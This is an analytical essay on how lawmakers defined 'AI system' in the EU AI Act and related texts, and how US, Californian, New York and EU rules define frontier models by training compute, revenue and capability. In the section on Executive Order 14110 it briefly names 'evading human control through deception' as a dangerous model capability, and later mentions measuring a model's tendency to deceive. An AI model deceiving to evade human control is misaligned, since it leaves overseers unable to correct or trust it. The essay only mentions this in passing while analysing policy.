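European lawmakers rewrote the AI Act's definition of an AI system several times between 2021 and 2023. In *The legal concept of artificial intelligence*, legal scholar Carlos Trincado Castán compares the drafts and collects the objections to each. The drafts show which programs lawmakers worried about covering or missing, and how much precision they gave up for wording that other countries would share.

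### Two earlier definitions

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, needed a definition of AI so that its AI Watch project could count and monitor those working on AI in Europe. There was no agreed list of what to include, so Samoili, López Cobo and colleagues (2020), in *AI Watch. Defining Artificial Intelligence*, collected 55 documents with definitions, the oldest from 1955. They found that most of the definitions were vague and described an ideal rather than anything measurable. They therefore proposed a taxonomy of fields, such as machine learning, computer vision, searching and optimisation, and a list of keywords that represent those fields. Researchers could search texts for the keywords to find organisations active in AI, and revise the list as the field changed.

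This is close to a political scientist's rule for counting wars. Mistakes do little harm, since a wrong match only adds one organisation to a total. The taxonomy includes the ethics and philosophy of AI because it was meant to help find people who work on those subjects, so a law that copied it would also regulate philosophers. Samoili and colleagues built it only for monitoring, and noted that simpler definitions would suit other purposes, such as surveys of businesses.

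The OECD had written its 2019 definition for governments. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for "human-defined objectives", influences "real or virtual environments" and operates with varying levels of autonomy. It does not use the word "intelligence", probably because the word is so hard to define. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American think tank, thought the definition was solid but hard to implement without examples of what is and is not AI.

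The US Congress put most of the OECD's wording into the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. It replaced the phrase about autonomy with a description of how an AI system perceives its surroundings, turns what it perceives into a model and draws inferences from the model.

### The list of techniques

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 kept much of the OECD's structure but tried to be more exact. It defined an AI system as software that generates outputs for human-defined objectives and that someone developed with at least one technique from a list, Annex I. The outputs included "content", more than a year and a half before ChatGPT came out. The list had three groups:

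- (a) machine learning, whether from labelled data, from unlabelled data or by trial and error;
- (b) logic- and knowledge-based approaches, for example expert systems, which apply rules that specialists have supplied;
- (c) statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation (which revises probabilities as evidence comes in), and search and optimisation methods.

Group (c) caused the most trouble. A route planner searches for the shortest road and a payroll program may compute an average, so both arguably use a listed technique. Glauner, an early critic, objected that the proposal would cover virtually every computer program, present or future. The Joint Research Centre's taxonomy also included searching and optimisation, but a broad category there only raised a count, while in a law it could impose duties.

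When the Commission invited comments, Intel, IBM and the trade group DigitalEurope were among those who said the definition was too broad, while AlgorithmWatch and the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence said it was too narrow. Supporters of a broad definition argued that software can violate someone's rights whatever technique it uses, and some suggested calling the law a "Software Act". Opponents pointed to the cost of compliance, which they expected to hurt small companies that make ordinary software the most. Estimates of that cost ranged from about €5,000 to €400,000, although the precision of those figures is disputed.

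Those who wanted a narrower definition disagreed about whether to include rule-based software. In March 2022 a draft opinion for the European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee proposed keeping machine learning and some optimisation methods but dropping logic-based systems, on the grounds that learning is what makes a system opaque and hard to predict, and that machine learning is easier to define than AI in general. The Governance in AI Research Group had already argued the opposite in its comments on the proposal, because an expert system can explain its advice convincingly even when the advice is wrong, which may make people more inclined to follow it.

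Several commentators also warned that developers could escape a closed list by switching to a technique that was not on it. The list was harder to apply than it seemed, because one of its entries, "statistical approaches", is hardly more exact than "AI".

### Two replacements for the list

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, agreed on its version in late 2022, and the Parliament followed in June 2023. Both deleted Annex I, but for different reasons.

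The Council wanted criteria "for distinguishing AI from more classical software systems". It moved groups (a) and (b) into the definition and added that an AI system "infers" how to achieve its objectives. It also wrote into the preamble that a system using only human-defined rules should not count as AI. The definition did not name group (c), but new recitals listed logistic regression, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation among the techniques of the other two groups. Trincado Castán reads the recitals as covering these techniques only where a developer uses them to build a machine learning or logic-based system. "Infers" is now the most important word in the definition, but he found no explanation in the Council's documents for adding it.

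The Parliament named no techniques and went back to the OECD's 2019 text. It argued in the preamble that matching the work of international organisations would bring legal certainty, harmonisation and wide acceptance. However, it replaced the OECD's "human-defined" objectives with "explicit or implicit" ones. This worried the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who thought the new wording encouraged science-fiction ideas about machines with goals of their own. The wording also has a more ordinary reading, in which a self-driving car has the explicit objective of getting from A to B and the implicit objective of not hitting anyone.

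So the Council prioritized a sharp boundary, while the Parliament prioritized wording that would last and that others already used. The Parliament's choice left its definition with little to exclude ordinary software. Its preamble said that the definition should rest on AI's capacity for learning, reasoning or modelling, but the definition itself included none of the three.

The OECD revised its definition of an AI system on November 8, 2023, a month before the EU's negotiators agreed on the AI Act. The definition in the final Act follows the revised one almost word for word.

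| | OECD, 2019 | Commission, 2021 | Council, 2022 | Parliament, 2023 | OECD, 2023, and the final Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of thing | Machine-based system | Software | System | Machine-based system | Machine-based system |
| Named techniques | None | Three groups | Two groups | None | None |
| Autonomy | Varying levels | Only in the preamble | "Elements of autonomy" | Varying levels | Varying levels |
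| Objectives | Human-defined | Human-defined | A given set | Explicit or implicit | Explicit or implicit |
| Inference | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Content as an output | No | Yes | Yes | Only in the preamble, as a kind of prediction | Yes |
| Adaptiveness | No | No | No | No | Yes, but not required |

Nearly everything new in the OECD's revised definition had already appeared in a European draft: "content" in the Commission's, inference in the Council's, and implicit objectives in the Parliament's. The news outlet Euractiv reported that the OECD had made the update "to inform EU's AI Act". The EU thus aligned itself with an international standard that its own drafts had helped to shape. A shared definition is useful to developers who sell in many countries, since they have fewer definitions to learn. But the agreement is little evidence that the wording is right, because the OECD and the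 EU did not arrive at it independently.

### Article 3(1), element by element

Article 3(1) of the Act contains the final definition. The European Commission's guidelines divide it into seven elements, six of which exclude very few systems.

An AI system must be *machine-based*, which includes quantum computers and biological systems that can compute. It must have some *autonomy*, but a program that works out an answer from what a user types, without further help, has enough. Only a system that people operate entirely by hand would not qualify. *Adaptiveness* means a system goes on learning while in use. The Act says a system "may" have it, so a system without it can still qualify. A system's *objectives* can be explicit or implicit. They differ from its intended purpose, the use its provider has in mind, which largely determines its risk class. Its *outputs* can be predictions, content,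 recommendations or decisions, and they must be able to *influence an environment*, which could be a warehouse or a database.

That leaves *inference*, which the Commission calls indispensable in its guidelines. Recital 12 gives it two meanings. One is the process of getting outputs from inputs, which almost any program does. The other is the ability to derive a model or an algorithm from inputs or data. The Commission takes the phrase "infers how to generate outputs" to refer to the second, and so to how developers build a system. Under the recital, the techniques for doing this "include" machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches. Groups (a) and (b) of the old annex therefore remain in the preamble, which guides interpretation but is not binding by itself. Trincado Castán considers them examples rather than a closed list, because a closed list would have brought back the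 approach the drafters had just dropped.

He also points out that the drafters wrote Article 3(1) to capture what is characteristic of AI, and left the task of identifying dangerous systems to the Act's rules on intended use. One benefit is that laws with other purposes can use the same definition, as a proposed directive on liability for AI did. The disadvantage is that equally risky software can fall outside the Act because of how it was built.

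### Four programs

The table shows how three of the texts apply to four familiar kinds of program. The entries follow the most natural reading of each text, and lawyers could dispute several of them.

| Program | Commission's proposal, 2021 | Final Act with Recital 12 | Commission's guidelines, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet formula | Outside, unless it uses statistics | Outside | Outside |
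| Credit score from logistic regression | Covered | Covered | Unclear, perhaps outside |
| Expert system | Covered | Usually covered | Covered, with one contrary remark |
| Chatbot built on a language model | Covered | Covered | Covered |

Recital 12 excludes a spreadsheet formula that adds 20% tax to a price, because a person wrote the rule and the computer only carries it out. This is so even though the formula runs on a machine and produces a number that may affect what a customer pays.

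Logistic regression is a standard statistical method for estimating the probability of an event, such as a borrower failing to repay. A very simple credit score, with invented numbers, might be:

score = −3 + 4 × (debt ÷ yearly income) + 0.8 × (missed payments)

probability of default = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score))

An applicant whose debts equal half her income and who has missed one payment gets a score of −0.2, and so a probability of 45%. If a computer chose the numbers −3, 4 and 0.8 by fitting the formula to past borrowers' records, it derived a model from data, and the program has the ability that Recital 12 describes. If a bank manager chose the same numbers from experience, people alone defined the rules and the program is not an AI system. Both programs would turn down the same applicants. The distinction makes sense as an account of what AI is, but an applicant refused a loan would not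 see why it matters.

Expert systems are harder to classify. MYCIN, a program from 1972, diagnosed infections from blood tests using rules that its developers had collected from doctors. It did not learn the rules from data, so it resembles the tax formula. But such a program has an inference engine, which combines rules to reach conclusions that nobody wrote down for that particular patient. Recital 12 includes inference "from encoded knowledge", and the guidelines count early medical expert systems as AI, but a few pages later they mention "non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining the difference. A programmer could also produce the same advice by writing out all the combinations in advance as ordinary instructions. Lawyers therefore still disagree about whether large rule-based programs, such as those that decide welfare claims, are AI systems.

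A chatbot built on a language model clearly fits the Act's definition, because its model learned from text to predict the next token, and the guidelines give such models as an example of machine learning. The OECD's 2019 definition was less clear about chatbots because it did not list "content" among a system's outputs, although one can describe a chatbot's answer as a series of predictions. An older chatbot that picks replies from a fixed menu would be outside the Act for the same reason as the spreadsheet formula.

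### What the guidelines exclude

The definition began to apply on February 2, 2025, according to the European Commission. Four days later, the Commission approved the content of its guidelines on the definition, and it formally adopted them in July. The guidelines exclude four groups of systems from the definition.

| Group | Example | The Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that improve mathematical optimisation | A model that speeds up a weather simulation by approximating how clouds behave | It can infer, but does not go beyond "basic data processing" |
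| Basic data processing | A dashboard that charts sales by region | It does not learn, reason or model |
| Classical heuristics (rules of thumb for finding good solutions) | A chess program that searches through possible moves | It applies predefined rules and does not learn from data |
| Simple prediction | Forecasting tomorrow's temperature as last week's average | A basic statistical rule can match its performance |

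Excluding the sales dashboard is uncontroversial, and under Recital 12 the definition should distinguish AI from "simpler traditional software". The other exclusions are difficult to derive from the Act. According to the recital, a system goes beyond basic data processing if it can infer. Yet under the guidelines, optimisation models can infer without going beyond basic data processing. The guidelines also treat many years of established use as a possible sign that a system does only basic data processing, but the definition does not mention age, and expert systems like MYCIN count as AI although they are half a century old.

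The treatment of chess has a similar problem. The guidelines list search among the knowledge-based AI techniques but exclude a chess program that works by searching, partly because it did not learn from data. Yet they count expert systems as AI, and those do not learn from data either.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, objected particularly to the fourth exclusion. ICCL's *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* criticises the "strange explanations" for leaving out AI techniques and describes performance as another "excuse". The guidelines acknowledge that the excluded prediction systems may technically use machine learning. Taken literally, a performance test would also exempt an elaborate neural network that predicted no better than a simple average. A system could then fall outside the Act because it worked badly, like the self-driving car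 in Schuett's example that fails to recognise pedestrians.

The guidelines give logistic regression as an example of a "well established" optimisation method. The sentence could mean that the definition excludes only tools for speeding up such methods, which would fit the Commission's examples about weather and satellites, or that it excludes regression models themselves. But the guidelines count fraud detection software that learned from labelled transactions as AI, and a bank can build such software with logistic regression.

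The Commission says that the vast majority of AI systems will have no duties under the Act, so excluding a system from the definition has an effect only if the Act regulates its use. Credit scoring is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. If the definition excludes regression, a bank can avoid the high-risk rules by using this older method to score applicants. That might have some benefit, since a regression with a few factors is easier to inspect than a neural network. But it can still produce unfair scores if the records used to fit it reflect past discrimination.

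The guidelines also make the definition less workable in one respect, because they warn against applying it "mechanically" and say that no exhaustive list of covered systems is possible. A company whose product resembles none of the examples therefore has to judge for itself what counts as basic. The Commission plans to update the guidelines as it gains practical experience and new cases arise, according to SCL's *European Commission publishes draft guidelines on AI system definition*.

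### A new name for the same systems

European drafters changed what the term "AI system" covered but kept the name. President Trump's order of September 2026 gave an existing definition a new name. Giella reports that the order defined "Super Intelligence" as "technologies and systems encompassed by the term 'artificial intelligence'" in an existing statute. Congress had adapted that statute's definition from the OECD's 2019 text.

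Agencies must use the new name in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants stay as they are, as the law firm Wiley explains in its client alert *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*.

The White House justified the name "Super Intelligence" by citing the abilities of "today's frontier systems", but the definition also covers much simpler systems. Bezerra and colleagues had criticised an earlier executive order that relied on the same statute, arguing that its definition included thermostats and missed generative AI. If they are right, the name now covers thermostats but may not cover chatbots. The law still treats thermostats as it did before, so their makers have no new duties.

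The change has still caused some confusion. Giella found both names on the State Department's page about one of its programmes, and half of the 12 projects in an Energy Department announcement had "AI" in their descriptions. California's governor ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence" whatever the federal government calls it. Wiley warns in an alert that federal terms may diverge from those in state laws, industry standards and companies' compliance programmes. People who know both names can translate between them easily enough. The greater risk is that readers will take "Super Intelligence" in its usual sense, a system that surpasses the best human minds, and assume that a rule about it does not cover simpler systems such as spam filters.

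The science adviser's proposal for a new statutory definition was due by November 28. Representative Ted Lieu of California has said that Congress will not use the new name for AI in general. He would reserve it for large language models that have reached or nearly reached superintelligence. That category is far smaller than the statute's and closer to what California calls a frontier model.

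## How frontier model definitions were drafted

The smaller category that Lieu has in mind entered American policy in October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The order called it the "dual-use foundation model" and defined it twice, first by a list of dangerous abilities and then by the amount of computing used in training. Later American laws kept the computing threshold, 10^26 operations, and dropped the list.

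### Two definitions in one order

Under the first definition, a dual-use foundation model was trained on broad data, had at least tens of billions of parameters and was useful in many contexts. It also performed well at tasks that pose a serious threat to security, the economy or public health, or could easily be modified to do so. *Legal Considerations* quotes the order's three examples: making it much easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model with these abilities counted even if its developer had added safeguards to keep users from using them.

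This definition describes the danger itself, but companies would have struggled to apply it. The order required reports from any company that was developing such a model or showed an intent to develop one. A company therefore had to know whether its model would qualify before the model existed and could be tested.

The order required the Commerce Department to write technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly. Until the department did so, companies had to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. In Kaplow's terms, the first definition was a standard and this placeholder was a rule, and only the placeholder determined which models companies had to report on.

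The two definitions did not cover the same models. By the usual formula of six operations per parameter per token, a model with 20 billion parameters would have to train on about 830 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations, more than 50 times as many as Llama 3.1 was trained on. A model of that size could be dangerous enough to meet the first definition but could not realistically meet the second.

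The order gave no reason for choosing 10^26. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, report that most supporters of the same figure in California saw it as a rough proxy for the generation of models after GPT-4, Gemini 1.5, Llama 3 and Claude 3. They add that no research had found models above the threshold especially likely to cause a catastrophe. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* also finds no strong technical basis for the figure, and notes that no model on the market exceeded it when Biden signed the order.

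The 10^26 threshold was a forecast of where the next generation of models would begin. That is a sensible way to choose a reporting threshold, because it leaves existing products alone and alerts the government when something larger arrives. But such a forecast is good for only one generation, and it doesn't measure how dangerous that generation will be. The first released model to cross the threshold was xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025, a month after President Trump revoked the order that had set the threshold.

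### From "or" to "and" in California

California's legislature took up the figure in 2024 in SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. The bill would have required developers of "covered models" to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that it would also have placed duties on computing providers and auditors, whereas SB 53 applies only to developers.

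The version the state senate passed in May 2024 covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations, or if it "could reasonably be expected" to perform about as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with that much computing in 2024. The second test was there because training methods improve. If developers learned to build an equally capable model with a tenth of the computing, the second test would still cover it.

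The capability test would have been awkward to apply at first. A developer would have had to compare its model with 2024 models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but no company had released one by the end of that year. The developer would therefore have had to estimate how well such a model would have scored. This would have become easier once large models came out, although developers could still have argued about which benchmarks were "commonly used".

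Opponents objected that the bill would stifle innovation, and the state assembly amended it repeatedly. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, critics of the threshold most often complained that it would eventually cover far more than frontier models as computing got cheaper. The final version dropped the capability test and added a minimum training cost. It covered models whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million, at average cloud prices when training began.

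*Legal Considerations* points out that this change reversed the direction in which the definition would adapt. The capability test was an alternative to the compute threshold, so it could only widen the definition, while the cost floor was an extra condition that could only narrow it. At first the floor excluded no models, because training with 10^26 operations already cost more than $100 million.

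The table uses invented figures to show how far the two versions could diverge. It is based on the assumptions that the computing needed to match a given level of performance halves every year, that 10^18 operations cost $1.50 in 2024, and that this price halves every two years. For each version, it gives the smallest amount of training compute that would bring a model under the definition if the statutory figure stayed at 10^26.

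| Version of SB 1047 | 2024 | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024, with the capability test | 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^24 |
| Final, with the cost floor | 10^26 | 1.3 × 10^26 | 2.7 × 10^26 |

After four years, the final version lets through models more than 40 times larger than the smallest ones the May version would catch. The final row comes from a simple formula:

effective threshold = the larger of 10^26 and ($100 million ÷ price per operation)

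From 2027, the final bill would have let a state agency replace the 10^26 compute figure, but it fixed the $100 million cost floor in the statute. In the example, an agency worried about cheap, dangerous models in 2028 could not have covered any more models by lowering the compute figure, even to zero, because the cost floor would still have excluded everything below 2.7 × 10^26. The agency could have narrowed the law by raising the figure, but only the legislature could have widened it.

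The bill also covered fine-tuned versions of covered models if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. At the 2024 price in the example, that much computing costs $45 million, so the $10 million minimum would also have had no effect until prices fell.

Both sides had made a reasonable forecast, since computing was getting cheaper and training methods were improving. They disagreed about whether the law should cover a model that is cheap to train and highly capable, like model E in the hypothetical country with two definitions. Supporters of the capability test wanted it covered, while supporters of the cost floor wanted to protect the kind of company that could afford to build it.

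The legislature had added the cost floor in response to complaints that the bill covered too much. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because he thought a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous.

### Europe's presumption

The EU's negotiators chose to treat training compute as evidence that a model poses systemic risk, rather than as the test itself. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3 defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. A model is presumed to have these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Its developer must then notify the Commission, but can try to rebut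 the presumption by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones.

A model trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations can also be covered. The Commission may designate it, on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a panel of independent scientists, if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above the threshold. Annex XIII lists seven criteria for this decision, including the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results and the number of users. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the European market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Reach matters separately from capability because a fault in a mediocre model can do a lot of damage if thousands of companies depend on it.

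Under the executive order's placeholder definition, by contrast, a model was covered if and only if it crossed the threshold. The European arrangement gives most developers a number they can check, and it lets the Commission deal with models that are dangerous despite modest training compute. It is less predictable for developers just below the threshold, who have to consider seven criteria with no fixed weights.

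When the negotiators reached agreement in December 2023, the Commission justified the 10^25 threshold by explaining that it captured the most advanced models of the day, OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. This accounts for much of the tenfold gap between the European and American thresholds. Both sides were looking at the same few models, but the Europeans set their threshold just below those models so that the law would apply to them, while the American one was set higher to catch their successors.

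Unlike the American definitions, the legal test of high-impact capabilities is relative, so a model must be more capable to meet it as the best models improve. Suppose the leading model scores 60 on a benchmark in one year and 90 two years later. A model that scores 60 meets the test in the first year and fails it in the third, although its capabilities, including any ability to help someone make a pathogen, have not changed.

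Whether this is a fault depends on what "frontier" is supposed to mean. If the law is about new abilities that nobody yet understands, a model two years behind the leaders is less of a concern, because people have had time to study it and prepare. If the law is about danger itself, the definition should set a fixed level of ability, as the executive order's first definition and SB 1047's capability test did. The Center for Data Innovation prefers a moving definition that keeps the category small, but it also wants the definition based on capabilities relevant to the risks the laws address. Those two aims will conflict if dangerous capabilities become common.

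The fixed presumption partly offsets the relative test. An older model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations is still presumed to be covered until its developer shows that it has fallen behind the most advanced models. As training runs grow, more ordinary models also cross the threshold. Under Article 51, the Commission can raise the threshold to exclude ordinary models or lower it to cover efficient ones as algorithms and hardware improve. It can also supplement the threshold with benchmarks and other indicators.

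### The laws of 2025 and 2026

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. It kept the 10^26 threshold but dropped the capability test and cost floor of his first bill. Its supporters narrowed the bill in the legislature in response to opposition. They raised the revenue figure for the strictest duties from $100 million to $500 million, excluded foundation models below the compute threshold, and removed the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covered.

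The revenue figure therefore came from bargaining at least as much as from analysis. Anthropic, which endorsed the bill, argued for exempting smaller companies because they are less likely to develop powerful models and should not bear unnecessary burdens. The first reason is a claim about risk that evidence could refute. The second would apply even if a small company's model were dangerous, and it is a better argument for lighter duties than for a full exemption. Anthropic called the 10^26 threshold "an acceptable starting point" but acknowledged that it might miss some powerful models.

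New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally used a definition closer to SB 1047's. Amendments in March 2026 replaced it with California's language, and Illinois then passed SB 315 with a matching definition. The comparison below draws mainly on the Center for Data Innovation.

| Law or draft | Compute line | Money test | Other route to coverage | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
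| EU AI Act | 10^25, as a presumption | None | Commission can designate a model | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million, for the strictest duties | None | In force |
| New York RAISE Act, original | 10^26 | Training compute costing over $100 million | Models distilled from a covered model | Replaced in March 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, amended | 10^26 | California's approach | None | Enacted |
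| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | California's approach | None | Enacted |
| Great American AI Act | 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million, for nearly all duties | None | Discussion draft; source of the FRONTIER Act |

New York's amendments both widened and narrowed the law. For example, the original definition would have excluded a model whose training takes 2 × 10^26 operations but costs only $60 million because computing has become cheaper, and the new definition covers it. The original was also written to cover models made by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a larger covered model. The new definition excludes such a model if this training takes 5 × 10^25 operations.

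The second change reduces accuracy more. Distillation is a well-known way to get much of a large model's ability at a fraction of the cost, and the clause New York removed was the only provision in these American statutes aimed at it. New York removed it for the sake of uniformity, which makes compliance easier for developers. A developer's calculation for California should now also work for New York and Illinois, provided officials in all three states agree on which operations count. California's wording on this is less detailed than the European Commission's guidelines.

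The federal draft also copied California. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, negotiated the Great American AI Act for months. According to LawAI, Trahan wrote that the announcement of the hacking abilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model, led her to support it. Yet the draft selects companies by training compute and revenue, regardless of their models' hacking abilities. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* describes the draft's main duties as publishing safety plans, reporting incidents and undergoing two audits a year. Only the draft's whistleblower protections apply to the whole industry.

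In July 2026, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a separate bill drawn from that draft (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The Act is still before Congress. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune have been preparing another bill, and Semafor reported in September that AI companies and advocacy groups were already commenting on its unpublished text.

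These texts also differ in who can change the compute threshold. The executive order gave the Commerce Department broad discretion to choose the conditions, including which features of a model to use. SB 1047 would have let an agency change only the compute figures. The EU's Commission can change the threshold and add indicators. SB 53 is the most recent but the least flexible, because it leaves any change to the legislature. The Center for Data Innovation proposes that Congress have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop a capability-based definition with industry and update it regularly.

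A flexible definition makes planning harder for developers, who have to plan training runs months ahead and could find that the threshold has changed. It also gives more power to whoever runs the agency. Legislators who distrust that person may prefer an outdated number to one an official can revise.

### Defining the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that lawmakers have been targeting models and would do better to target the companies that develop them. They accept that laws need proxies, but theirs would be characteristics of the developer, such as its annual spending on AI research or computing. They estimate that five to ten American companies produce frontier systems, at a cost of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

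One argument against defining frontier models by training compute is that it has become a worse proxy for capability. In September 2024, the month Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI introduced o1, which works through a problem at length before answering. It did much better than earlier models at mathematics and coding, partly because it used more computing for each answer, which a training threshold does not count. OpenAI also released o1-mini, a far smaller model that outperformed many frontier models on such tasks and almost certainly fell below the bill's training-compute threshold. A few months later, o3-mini matched the full-sized o1 in mathematics and coding.

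Training compute has also become harder to define. When lawmakers first proposed these thresholds, about 99% of a model's training compute went into the initial stage, in which the model learns to predict text. By mid-2025, industry observers estimated that later stages used 10% to 20%. Ball and Ramakrishnan list questions a legislature would have to answer. If a training run crashes and restarts from an earlier point, does the repeated computing count twice? Does an experimental technique count if it fails to improve the model? If a model goes on learning while people use it, does all the computing used to run it count as training compute?

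Their hardest case concerns AI that does AI research. Suppose a company uses a covered model to discover a much more efficient design, then uses that design to build a second model with too little computing to cross the threshold. The company could not have built the second model without the first, so a law might reasonably cover both. But human researchers may have contributed to the discovery, and the second model may help discover a third design. A law that covered such chains would need a rule for dividing credit at every step.

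Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that these questions can be answered, but each has several plausible answers. Two states with identical thresholds could classify the same model differently, and a company could choose its training methods or accounting to stay below the threshold. Regulators would then have to investigate how companies train their models, which would not directly improve safety.

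They also don't think that a law could simply name the dangerous properties. Researchers still disagree about how to measure a tendency to deceive, for example, and about whether laboratory experiments predict what a model will do in ordinary use. One purpose of the law is to find out which properties are dangerous, so it has to apply before anyone knows. Any dangerous property would probably appear during training, when the model is hardest to assess.

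A company test avoids this problem. It also better fits duties a developer may have that aren't tied to a particular model, such as protecting trade secrets about training methods or watching for employees who sabotage its safety systems. American law already regulates companies this way in banking and insurance, where risky products change faster than the rules.

A company's spending, like training compute, is a proxy for risk, and the evidence from o1-mini partly counts against it. If capable models keep getting cheaper, a company with a modest budget will eventually be able to build a dangerous one, and a spending test will miss it just as a compute threshold would. The best argument for the proposal is that the largest developers will probably encounter new dangers first, so requiring them to report what they find would give everyone else a warning. This argument supports a law meant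 to gather evidence much better than it supports one meant to prevent harm from every dangerous model.

A spending test can also cover too much. A large retailer might spend a billion dollars a year on software that predicts demand, which has little to do with frontier risks. Ball and Ramakrishnan exclude narrow systems like this from their proposal, but a law would then have to specify which spending counts. Its drafters would have to define which AI is general enough to matter and separate the company projects that count from those that don't. The company test was supposed to avoid both problems. Westover and Sheffield faced the second problem when they tried to define "capabilities activities".

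The choice of financial measure also affects which developers a definition covers. Revenue is easy to check because companies already report it to tax authorities and investors, but a new laboratory can raise billions of dollars and train a very large model before it sells anything. A spending test would cover that laboratory but is harder to audit. One provision of a draft statute by Ball instead uses an average of 25 million monthly users in the United States over the previous year. This is a reasonable measure of how many people a product could affect, but it would miss a powerful model that a company used only internally.

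American legislatures have in effect combined model-based and company-based definitions. SB 53 applies a test to the model and then, for the strictest duties, a second test to the company. Like any added condition, the company test can reduce over-inclusion but not under-inclusion, so a rich company whose best model took 9 × 10^25 operations to train, which is below the model threshold, has no duties under SB 53.

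### The dispute over 10^25

Anthropic's proposals first used financial criteria to decide which developers to cover, and later added a training compute threshold. Its first federal proposal, in 2025, set cut-offs of around $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in research or capital spending, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) recommended covering developers that develop models taking more than 10^25 operations to train and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

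Anthropic asked for a compute threshold ten times lower than the one it had accepted in California. It based the scope on its "current understanding of training requirements for potentially dangerous models", and added that the computing needed to train a dangerous model may fall further, in which case a capability threshold might make sense. This justification is based on danger, whereas those for the earlier figures referred to particular generations of models. The framework does not give the evidence for it. Kaplan later disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below 10^26, so that threshold would have been a poor choice.

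The lower threshold would cover few companies at present because of the second condition. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and perhaps Meta.

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The next day, David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, wrote that some of its ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies" but that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). On November 30 he added that the proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOPs was about a hundredth of the computing behind leading models, and that large laboratories could absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones (EconoTimes,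 *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*).

A year earlier, Sacks had already accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and of damaging startups, as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Regulatory capture means companies shape rules to suit themselves, for example by making it harder for smaller rivals to compete. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, answered that simple rules with thresholds to protect startups could benefit "the entire ecosystem", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture*.

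Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar defence in August 2026, two months before the leak. He wrote that the company tries "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies" while helping smaller competitors. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports that he said many of the rules Anthropic had supported exempted companies with revenue or spending below a certain level.

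After the leak, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the draft put the framework's ideas into legislative language. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his response to criticisms of the bill's effect on state laws, the procedure for blocking a model, the level of harm that would justify blocking one, and how the rules would be updated. He did not address the compute line, so the closest thing to an answer to Sacks is the exemption for smaller companies that Clark and Amodei had defended earlier.

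The quality of the answer depends on the second condition. The table applies three tests to hypothetical developers. The first uses only the 10^25 operations threshold, and the second is the framework's combined test.

| Developer | Largest model | AI revenue | AI research spending | 10^25 alone | Framework | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading laboratory | 8 × 10^25 | $20 billion | $10 billion | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
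| Startup | 3 × 10^25 | $50 million | $100 million | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| The same startup, after growing | 3 × 10^25 | $600 million | $300 million | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Rich laboratory with no product | 2 × 10^26 | None | $1.5 billion | Covered | Covered | Basic duties only |

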